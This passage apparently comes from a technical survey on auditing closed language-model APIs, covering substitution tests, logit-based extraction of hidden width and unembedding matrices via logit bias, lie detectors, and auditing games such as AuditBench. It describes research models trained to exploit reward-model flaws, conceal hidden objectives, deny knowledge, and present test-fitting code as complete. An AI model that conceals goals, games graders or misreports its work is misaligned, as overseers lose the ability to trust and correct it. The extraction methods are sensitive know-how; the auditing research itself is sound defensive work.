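A larger sample also makes a test more sensitive to differences that don't come from a change of model. If the provider's GPU shifts the scores slightly but consistently, a test with a large enough sample will flag the provider. Zhu and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they compared the same Llama model on two types of GPU. Their test flagged a difference 9.4% of the time, and model equality testing did so 14.2% of the time, although both rates should have been 5%. Formatting can have a larger effect. One Mistral endpoint dropped the space at the start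 of each reply, and model equality testing flagged it every time. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21.1%.

Auditors can allow for this by measuring how much honest set-ups differ from each other and flagging only larger differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is hard to decide which set-ups to include. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, running the unmodified weights in Hugging Face Transformers instead of vLLM produced differences about as large as storing the keys and values in 8 bits. A test that accepts the change of software as noise will therefore have trouble detecting 8-bit storage.

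In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) extend the allowance to honest providers' undocumented settings, such as temperature, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts. When they recalibrated model equality testing and the rank-based test to tolerate such settings, neither test had any power to detect a provider that replaced 10% of replies, even with 200 requests.

Their own method relies on the idea that an honest setting makes all replies slightly unusual, while mixing makes a few replies very unusual. For each reply, they use the claimed model's weights to calculate

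z = Σ(s − H) / √Σv

where the sums run over the reply's tokens. Here s is a token's surprisal (minus the logarithm of its probability), H is the surprisal the model would expect at that position, and v is its variance. They choose the temperature that brings the average z closest to zero, which cancels most of the shift that affects every reply. Finally, they count the replies with z above 3 and flag the API if there are more than an honest set-up would normally produce.

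With 200 requests, this method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints serving the advertised model. It almost never detected one deployment of the previous Qwen release when that model wrote long replies.

The method also tolerates quantisation by design. Mei and colleagues counted 4-bit weights as legitimate, and endpoints serving 4-bit models passed when replies were short. This may suit a customer checking whether the provider has swapped in a cheaper model, but it is less suitable for someone who wants to apply SAE features found in 16-bit weights, because Duan found that plain rounding to 4 bits can damage many of them.

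### Tracking a model over time

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model has changed can compare it with its own earlier outputs, which requires no weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the one-letter prompt "x", request a single token and record the log-probabilities of the leading candidates. They repeat this to average out the noise, and later do the same again. The test statistic is

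S = (1/K) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are token i's average log-probabilities in the two periods, and K is the number of tokens observed. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

One token is enough because fine-tuning and quantisation usually change weights throughout the network, which affects the reply to almost any prompt. In tests on 290 altered versions of five open models, the method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though small LoRA updates were harder to detect. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

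The same researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method responds to changes in software and hardware as well as changes to the model, so without confirmation the researchers can't tell how many of the 37 were changes to a model.

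Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The method in the 2026 study that detected Together AI's redirect needs only the text an API returns. It searches for prompts where the two most likely next tokens have almost equal probabilities. At temperature 0, numerical noise makes the API sometimes return one token and sometimes the other. A small change to the weights widens the gap between their probabilities, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

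This method had an AUROC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year. Over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes on 53 commercial endpoints. But it requires a very low temperature and a visible first token. GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities and has no temperature setting, so neither tracking method can monitor it as designed. Tracking also can't show that the API was serving the advertised model when monitoring began.

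### Attestation and proofs

With the provider's help, an auditor can get more direct evidence than a statistical test of ordinary replies. The table compares four approaches.

| Approach | What it certifies | Cost | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared random seed | The tokens are the ones the claimed model would have sampled, apart from noise | The auditor runs the text through the model once | The provider shares the seed, and the auditor needs the weights |
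| Activation fingerprint | The claimed model's activations match the text | Usually a few bytes per token, plus the auditor's run | The provider changes its serving software, and the auditor needs the weights |
| Hardware attestation | Particular software and weights are running on a protected processor | Under 3% of throughput on a busy server | The provider and the chip maker, plus someone who publishes the expected hashes |
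| Zero-knowledge proof | The output follows from the input and a fixed set of weights | Minutes or more per pass through the model | The provider generates the proofs |

Karvonen and colleagues developed versions of the first two. If the auditor knows the random seed, sampling becomes almost deterministic, and over 98% of an honest provider's tokens match the auditor's. The auditor measures how far the remaining tokens are from the ones the claimed model would have chosen. This method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while detecting 8-bit storage of keys and values took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

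To make an activation fingerprint, the provider multiplies each activation vector by a random matrix agreed with the auditor and sends the much shorter result. The auditor does the same with their own copy of the model and compares the results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation, because quantisation changes the activations even when it doesn't change the chosen tokens. But the fingerprint verifies only the activations, not how the provider produced the text, because the provider could write the text by some other means and then run it through the real model to get valid fingerprints.

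Hardware attestation uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot secretly alter. The processor signs a hash of what is running there, and the customer compares it with the expected hash. Anyone can calculate the expected hash for an open-weight model from the published files. If the model is closed, an unchanged hash would still show that the weights are the same as before, without revealing them.

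Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an NVIDIA H100 GPU running Llama-3-8B. Throughput fell from 971 to 943 tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests, and by 15% with only one. Customers still have to trust the chip maker. They also need to be able to inspect the serving software, because a hash proves little if they don't know what code it represents.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider commits to a set of weights, then proves, without disclosing the weights, that it used them. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B, and another, zkLLM, that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-13B. At one pass per token, a 2,000-token reply would take more than 18 days with zkLLM. A single proof covering the finished text might be much faster, because a transformer can process all the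 tokens in one pass, but even 803 seconds is too slow for an ordinary chat service.

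## Inferring a closed model's internals from its outputs or from an open model

An auditor who has confirmed which model an API is serving still can't read its activations, but can try to infer its internals from its outputs or from an open-weight model. Outputs can reveal a little about the last layer, but not how the earlier layers work. Open models are a better source of hypotheses, although many of the details researchers find in one are specific to its weights.

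### The rank of the logits

The unembedding matrix W turns the final hidden state (the normalised residual stream after the last layer) into a much longer list of logits, so the logits can't all vary independently.

A toy model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens. The rows of its matrix W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| | Hidden state | "cat" | "dog" | "fish" | "bird" |
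|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Prompt B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Prompt C | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose a model's hidden state has width two, and its logits for prompt C are three times those for prompt A plus twice those for prompt B. An outsider who sees only the logits can work out this relationship. The logits for any other prompt will also be a weighted sum of the logits for A and B. The number of linearly independent lists of logits is called the rank, and here it is two, the same as the width of the hidden state.

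In general, let the columns of a matrix Q be the logits for n prompts, and let the columns of H be the hidden states. Then

Q = WH, so rank(Q) ≤ h

where h is the hidden width. With more than h varied prompts, the rank normally equals h. Log-probabilities work too, because they differ from the logits only by a constant for each prompt, which centring removes.

Rounding adds a little noise in every direction, so researchers look at Q's singular values, which measure how much the logits vary in each independent direction. These values drop sharply after the last direction in which the logits vary by more than rounding noise. For Pythia-1.4B, whose hidden width is 2,048, the drop comes after the 2,047th value.

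### What outsiders recovered in 2024

Two groups used this fact on commercial models at about the same time. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, studied several OpenAI models with the company's permission. The API returned only the five highest log-probabilities, but it also let users add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens. Adding a large bias B to four tokens pushes them into the top five, next to the token R that was already the favourite. If z is a token's original logit and y is the log-probability the API returns, then

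zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this for four tokens at a time gives every logit relative to R. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that takes about 25,000 requests per prompt.

Carlini and colleagues found that OpenAI's ada and babbage models have hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered their unembedding matrices for about $4 and $12. OpenAI confirmed the results. The researchers also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

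Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values of its outputs dropped between index 4,600 and 4,650, but the researchers guessed that the width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would make the model look wider. This guess is plausible but uncertain, since OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two.

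Even a perfect attack of this kind leaves the matrix ambiguous. For any invertible h × h matrix G,

Wx = (WG)(G⁻¹x)

so the matrix WG with hidden state G⁻¹x gives exactly the same logits as W with x. Carlini and colleagues therefore recovered WG for an unknown G. They prove that no one can recover W exactly from the logits of a transformer with a residual stream. Rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match, for example, changes no output.

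Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. According to the researchers' web article, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), both companies restricted requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. The attack is still possible but more expensive. An attacker with logit bias alone can adjust the bias until a different token becomes the most likely, which shows the difference between the two tokens' logits. Carlini and colleagues' best method of this kind needed 3.7 requests per logit, while the original attack needed 0.25. Anthropic's models were not vulnerable because its API had never offered logit bias.

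### Why earlier layers remain hidden

Someone who has WG and a full set of logits can solve for the final hidden state, up to the same unknown G. They can then train a new linear probe on that state, because the probe's weights can absorb G. This gives outsiders useful access to the model's internals, but only at the end of the network.

Researchers can't infer anything about the earlier layers from the final residual stream alone, because many different sets of attention and MLP outputs add up to the same stream. They also can't extend the attack to earlier layers, because it relies on the last step being a single matrix multiplication. Carlini and colleagues write that even one nonlinear step would break the attack, and they see no obvious way to reach a second layer.

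Later research has extracted more from the last layer. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) relies on the geometry of that layer. The final normalisation puts every hidden state on a sphere, which the unembedding matrix stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. Fitting that ellipse would remove much of the ambiguity in G. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta fitted it for a model with one million parameters and a width of 64. But the fitting time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model with a width of 4,096 would take about 64⁶, or 69 billion, times as long.

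Anyone who knows a model's ellipse can use it to identify that model's outputs. A single full set of log-probabilities was enough to distinguish the final version of OLMo 2 7B from the checkpoint just before it. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) describes a similar signature that is based only on the order of the tokens and changes completely with any change to the weights. People can use these signatures to identify a set of weights, but not to learn what the weights do.

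Outputs also have structure over longer texts. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built a table of logits with a row for each of up to 10,000 opening texts and columns for the tokens that might follow various continuations. The table had approximately low rank, which they showed was not explained by the low rank of the last layer. They also wrote a prompt's row as a combination of rows for nonsense prompts, and used this to generate a coherent continuation of the prompt by querying the model only on the nonsense.

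It is tempting to read this as a discovery about the model's internal state. But *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) explains that a model with exactly low rank is equivalent to a much simpler network. That network keeps a short state vector and multiplies it by a matrix chosen by each new token:

xₜ = A(yₜ, t) xₜ₋₁

Here yₜ is the token at position t. This network has no attention heads or MLPs, yet it would give the same outputs. Low rank is therefore a property of the function a model computes, and a transformer may compute that function quite differently.

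### Changing the input

By editing the prompt, a researcher can measure how much each word affects the answer. If y is the original answer, x is the prompt and x₋ᵢ is the prompt without its i-th word, the word's effect is

log P(y | x) − log P(y | x₋ᵢ)

If removing a word lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the word's effect on the log probability is log 3, or about 1.1. Sampling gives a rougher estimate. If the answer appears in 80 of 100 replies to the original prompt and 60 of 100 replies to the edited one, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points.

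Removing a word from a prompt and measuring how the output changes gives the correct effect of that edit, apart from sampling error. That effect does not measure how much the model "used" the word. Suppose a prompt mentions both the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, and either is enough to make the model answer "Paris". Removing only one has no effect, so both would score close to zero, but removing both would show that they matter. Like other output tests, this one supports claims about the model's behaviour and not about its mechanism.

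### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

Outputs can also help detect states that a single reply doesn't reveal. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) counted an answer as a lie if it was false and the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. After each suspected lie, they asked the model the same 48 yes-or-no questions, each from the same point in the conversation. Some questions were about lying, such as "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?", and others were nonsense. A logistic regression used the 48 answers to estimate the probability that the original statement was a lie.

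They trained this detector only on GPT-3.5, which they had prompted to lie about factual questions. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on new topics. It fell to 0.76 in role-playing scenarios where the model had a reason to lie but had not been told to, such as selling an unhealthy dog. When the model agreed with a wrong answer suggested by a user, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance. Using the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers raised that last score to 0.74.

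The detector seems to measure a tendency to keep lying. Its estimates correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the probability that the model would lie in its next replies, and it could raise a false alarm when a prompt encouraged lying but the model hadn't lied yet. Pacchiardi and colleagues say they don't know why nonsense questions work, so their result identifies a pattern of behaviour but not the mechanism behind it.

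Newer tests are less encouraging. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute retrained a version of the detector for each model. On prompted lies, its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.85. They also fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that each model's reasoning mentioned the secret. On these models, the detector's balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, and its AUROC was 0.62.

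The detector also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to hide the same belief about gender, so fine-tuning wasn't the only cause, and the detector seems unsuited to this type of lie. A linear probe on activations failed in much the same way, with its score falling from 0.85 to 0.52. The best detector, a separate language model that read the chain of thought, scored 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the chain of thought revealed the belief.

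### Predicting errors from a model's answers about itself

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, used a similar method to predict whether an answer was correct. They asked the model about 50 questions such as "Do you think your answer is correct?", recorded the probability of "yes" each time, and trained a linear classifier on these numbers. For GPT-4o-mini, the classifier's AUROC was 0.73 on school mathematics problems and 0.79 on programming problems. Asking only how confident the model was gave 0.55 and 0.52.

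If the API doesn't return probabilities, users can estimate them by sampling each answer several times. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered the AUROC by less than two points.

On open-ended questions, the method usually beat a linear classifier that used the hidden state at the last token, even though that classifier needs white-box access. Each follow-up question makes the model process its answer again, and the classifier didn't use the activations from those extra runs. It also had to fit thousands of weights, which makes overfitting more likely. The result therefore doesn't mean that the outputs contain information missing from the activations, since the activations produce the outputs. A probe on the activations during the follow-up questions would be a fairer comparison.

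Sam and colleagues treat the answers as "abstract inputs to a predictive model", not as explanations. A "no" to "Are your responses free from bias?" might help predict a wrong answer in mathematics even if it isn't a true statement about bias. The method supports a claim about when the model makes mistakes, but not about why it makes them.

### Asking a model to explain itself

A model's explanation of its own answer is more output, so researchers have to test it against something. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether the explanation helps another model to predict what the first one will do. The second model sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly changed question, and predicts the new answer. It does this with and without the explanation, and

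gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it

If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, for example, the gain is 8 points. The paper found that self-explanations help. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found the same for human participants, although the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers changed the questions. The explanations helped partly by making people less likely to assume the model would repeat its first answer.

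A model can also write the input used to test it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit a text so that their own classification of it would change, then had them classify the edited text to check. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Their predictions improved, including on a type of test that wasn't in the training data, where the prompt contains a hint such as a suggested answer.

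All of these tests compare explanations with behaviour, so passing them doesn't show that an explanation describes the computation. For example, a model's explanation might be that it adds two numbers by carrying digits. That explanation would predict the model's sums perfectly even if its layers used another method.

Researchers need internal measurements to test a claim about mechanism. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to describe what their internal features respond to and predict how activation patching would change their answers. These models explained themselves more accurately than other models trained for the same task did. This suggests that a model can learn to use information about itself that others lack. But both the training and the test required white-box access, and the models often lacked the ability before training.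 Izawa and colleagues also found that models without such training failed to report their own quantisation. An outsider who asks a closed model about its features can't check the reply.

### What a stand-in model has to share

The alternative is to study an open-weight model in place of the closed one. This assumes that the two models are alike in the relevant way. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five senses in which two models can have "the same" mechanism: what a component does, when it forms during training, where it is, how it connects to other components, and which region of weight or activation space it corresponds to. The table adapts this list.

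| What the models share | Example of a claim | What would confirm it in a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Both repeat a sequence they saw earlier in the prompt | Outputs |
| Component | Both have attention heads that find the earlier sequence | Attention patterns, plus an intervention on the heads |
| Position | These heads are in the middle layers of both | The same tests in every layer |
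| Direction | Both represent refusal as a direction in the residual stream | Activations, plus adding or removing the direction |

Only the first row can be checked through an ordinary API. Researchers can still use a mechanism found in a stand-in model to predict how the closed model will behave. If the prediction fails, the mechanism probably doesn't carry over in that form. A correct prediction is weaker evidence, because any model that can copy text will repeat a sequence, whichever components do the copying.

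### Different random seeds

Models that differ only in their random seed are the easiest case, because they share an architecture and training data. Trott studied nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, and looked for heads that attend to the previous token. For each head, Trott calculated

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

where n is the number of tokens in a sentence, A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last.

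These heads appeared in every model roughly 1,000 steps into training, after about two billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 across seeds of one model and 0.95 across models of different sizes. The shared starting time is better evidence than these correlations, because any two curves that start low, rise and level off will be highly correlated.

The heads' location was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. A head's number within its layer is even less meaningful, since swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change what the model computes.

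Trott measured where the heads attend, but not what they contribute to the model's predictions. He and colleagues did test this for a different task, and found that the number of heads the answer depended on varied between seeds of Pythia-160m. Different seeds can therefore develop the same kind of head at the same time and still spread a task across different numbers of heads.

### Base models and fine-tuned versions

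An open model is a more convincing stand-in for a closed one if the closed model is a fine-tuned version of it. The space that the models' logits lie in can sometimes reveal this relationship. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) note that if a company fine-tunes an open model without changing the unembedding matrix, the logits change but the space stays the same. A different space doesn't rule out the relationship, because even slight fine-tuning of that matrix would hide it.

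A probing method that works on one model may not work as well on another with the same origin. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe to read a model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?". When a prompt told an ordinary model to hide its belief about the user's gender, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. On models fine-tuned to hide beliefs or abilities, the median balanced accuracy was only 0.65, even with a new probe trained for each model. They attribute the drop to the fine-tuning, which is plausible given the result with the prompt.

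*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) includes a useful control for this kind of comparison. The researchers studied models fine-tuned with LoRA adapters to deny knowing the user's gender, and ran each conversation through both the fine-tuned model and its base model. If a detector separates lies from honest replies equally well in both, it must be responding to the text, because the base model never learned the secret. One of their detectors did slightly better than random directions on the fine-tuned Llama model and failed on the fine-tuned Mistral model.

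### Different model families

Al Zami and colleagues also provide one of the more careful tests across families. They studied Llama-3.3-70B and models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. In each one, they recorded activations while the model played deceptive and honest roles, and computed

d = (average activation in deceptive roles) − (average activation in honest roles)

They then scored each reply by how far its activations pointed along d. They had to compute d separately for every model because a direction is defined in one model's own coordinates, and another model's activations may not even have the same number of dimensions.

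On three of the four models, the direction from the same procedure ranked lies across several datasets better than probes trained on a single dataset did. The procedure failed on Qwen, even with roles that Qwen played more reliably.

Success on a dataset could also be misleading. In one dataset, the models denied knowing the answers to dangerous questions that they had previously answered correctly. Nearly all of Llama's lies in it were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. When Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies with the same wording, such as "I do not know the answer.", the role-play directions did no better on Llama and Qwen than random directions could. A second direction, based on the difference between questions a model can answer and questions nobody can, separated the identical replies clearly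 on two models, narrowly on a third and not at all on the fourth.

These directions work in Llama but not in Qwen, so studying Llama alone would not show whether they work in other large chat models. An API user would have no way of knowing which of the two a closed model resembled.

Detectors based on outputs are easier to move between models, because a question has much the same meaning whichever model receives it. Pacchiardi and colleagues applied their GPT-3.5 detector unchanged to five fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B. Its AUROC was at least 0.87 on four of them but 0.46 on the fifth. Sam and colleagues' error predictor scored 0.83 when they trained it on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and tested it on the 70-billion-parameter version.

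### Which findings carry over

General descriptions of what a component does have transferred best between models. The standard example is induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Trott cites research that found them in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and at similar relative depths. They are probably so common because every language model has to predict text that repeats itself. Relations between outputs can also transfer. Golowich and colleagues found that if one prompt's row of logits was a mixture of other prompts' rows in one model, much the same mixture held in other models.

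Methods for finding a direction do not work reliably across all models. He et al. found a refusal direction in all five models they tested, but the directions for lying worked in only some model families. A researcher can expect a closed chat model to have something like a refusal direction, but a claim about its lie direction would be a guess.

The most specific findings apply only to one set of weights. These include the index of a head, the smallest set of heads that carries an answer, the entries of a direction vector, the features of a particular SAE and the threshold of a probe. Researchers have to measure them again after fine-tuning, which they can't do for a closed model without access to its internals.

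## Do audits with internal access find more than audits without it?

Researchers have tested whether internal access helps by training a model to have a hidden behaviour, then asking auditors with different tools to find it. Because the researchers know the hidden behaviour of this "model organism", they can tell whether an auditor is right, which is rarely possible with a commercial model. So far, internal tools have helped on some models and hurt on others, and in the largest comparison the most successful tools worked only by sampling the model's text.

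### Four teams and one hidden objective

In the best-known test, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use when training chat models. For example, if the graders overrated recipes containing chocolate, the model would add chocolate to dishes that don't need it. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Lamerton and Roger note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that asking the model directly never revealed the objective under realistic conditions.

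Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find the objective.

This result favours deeper access, but the evidence comes from one model, and only one team lacked that access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the game can't show how much each one helped. Both seem to matter. When Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning.

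### AuditBench

The largest comparison is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which contains 56 models with hidden behaviours. All the models in the main experiments are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The 14 behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and presenting code as a complete solution when it only passes the test cases.

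Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Transcript-trained models learned from 3,000 chats that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 invented documents that described PRISM-4's behaviour. Their summary of the work reports that, after this training, transcript-trained models admitted the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and document-trained models on about 51%. The researchers then trained every model to stop admitting its behaviour. The milder method used examples of replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Using both ways of planting and both ways of hiding for each of 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

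The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. Each run ended with up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Each configuration had 16 runs per model, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

The table gives the paper's reported overall success rates for tools that only sample text. In the last column, a second model helped by writing up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

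| Tool | What it does | Agent alone | With a helper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Sends messages and reads replies | 35.5% | not tested |
| Prefilling | Supplies the opening words of the model's reply | 34.5–35.0% | 51.6% |
| User sampling | Makes the model write the user's next message | 34.5–35.0% | 53.2% |
| Text completion | Makes the model continue raw text, outside any chat | 34.5–35.0% | 58.0% |
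| Petri | Supplies transcripts of automated test conversations | 30.9% | not tested |

Petri is an open-source auditing program. One model talks to the target, starting from short written scenarios, and another scores the transcripts for concerning behaviour. Here it ran 106 standard scenarios three times and gave the agent the 50 highest-scoring transcripts. Most of those scenarios concern sabotage, but few of the 14 behaviours involve it.

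Text completion leads because of its results on the document-trained models. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the models with milder denial training and 82.6% on those with stronger denial training. The four groups of models are the same size, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the transcript-trained models. This makes sense, because a model that learned about its behaviour from raw documents is likely to reproduce that information when it continues one.

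### Black-box tools that customers may not have

The tools in the table don't need activations, but an ordinary API customer may not be able to use the best ones. Sheshadri and colleagues describe plain chat as similar to what most APIs offer. Prefilling requires an API that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply, and Anthropic's API doesn't allow this for Claude Fable 5.1. Text completion and user sampling require control over the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, which a chat interface normally inserts automatically.

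Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the whole input and can do all three. For an outside auditor of a closed model, the realistic baseline may be closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%, unless the developer provides extra controls.

### What the internal tools added

AuditBench tested five tools that use a model's internals. Two were steering vectors, one meant to make the model more honest and one meant to imitate the effect of a prefilled confession. The others were SAE features, the logit lens and activation oracles, which describe activations in words. The table compares the tools' average success rate with that of plain chat.

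| Denial training | Document-trained models | Transcript-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Milder | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Stronger (KTO) | Fell by 3.5 points | Fell by 3.8 points |

Internal tools therefore clearly helped on only one of the four groups. Even in that group, honesty steering did 11 points worse than plain chat, which would put it at about 29%. The other four tools would then have averaged about 51%, so the overall figure of 46.9% understates how useful they were.

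The gains could be large for individual behaviours. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with SAE features and 14 with activation oracles. The SAE features pointed to AI governance and regulation, so the agent started asking about policy. But prefilling and text completion, each used with a helper model, succeeded in 15 runs without access to internals.

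Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No internal tool helped uncover this behavior. User sampling with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, because the model wrote user messages that mentioned working at Anthropic.

These results depend on how well the researchers built each tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) replaced AuditBench's honesty steering with a version that used different contrasting examples and added the vector differently. On document-trained models, the agent's success rate rose to about 83–91%, compared with 35–39% for the original tool and 42–44% without steering, which roughly matches text completion with a helper. The experiment covered no transcript-trained models, on which AuditBench's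 internal tools had helped least. Still, the result is a good reason not to read AuditBench's ranking as a limit on what internal access can achieve.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study and train it with a LoRA adapter. The auditor records activations from the target model, then gives the oracle a prompt containing one placeholder token for each recorded vector, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive review?" After an early layer, the software adds each recorded vector v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

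h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by ‖v‖ and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives the added vector the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v length 50, the software shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. The oracle can therefore accept activations from layers where vectors are much longer or shorter than its own.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about a system prompt or classified a text, and in others it predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations. None of the activations came from a fine-tuned model, yet the oracle could extract some information that fine-tuning had added. For models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

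The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three secret-keeping tasks. That method prefilled the start of a user's message with words such as "The secret is" and had the model finish it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), which introduced these tasks, also found prefilling highly effective.

It is hard to tell how much an oracle learns from a model's internal state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that it may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an auditor could simply have read the transcript. To test this, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then recorded activations from a prompt that gave only a person's name. The oracles were right about details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time for three open models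 and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Untrained open models scored about 5%. The oracles therefore got some information that was not in the prompt, but most of their answers were wrong.

Oracles also tend to give an answer even when they have little evidence, because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty. An auditor should treat an oracle's answer as a lead to check by other means.

### Why a good tool may not help an agent

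Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test did not improve the agent's results, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool enough. When it was given text completion without a helper model, it never tried the tool in two thirds of runs. Adding a helper model, which wrote many varied prompts whenever the agent called the tool, solved much of this problem.

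Other tools distracted the agent. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with plain chat. They more often identified a model that deferred to users even when the users were wrong, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with plain chat. But for a model that withheld information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 runs to 37.

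In other cases the agent saw good evidence and misunderstood it. When auditing the model that wrote code to fit the test cases, the agent saw SAE features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. It then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked whether the model's code worked on other inputs.

The gap is partly due to this particular agent, since a stronger one might use the same evidence better. An experiment with one agent tests the tool and the auditor together, so a poor result doesn't mean the activations lack the information.

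### False alarms

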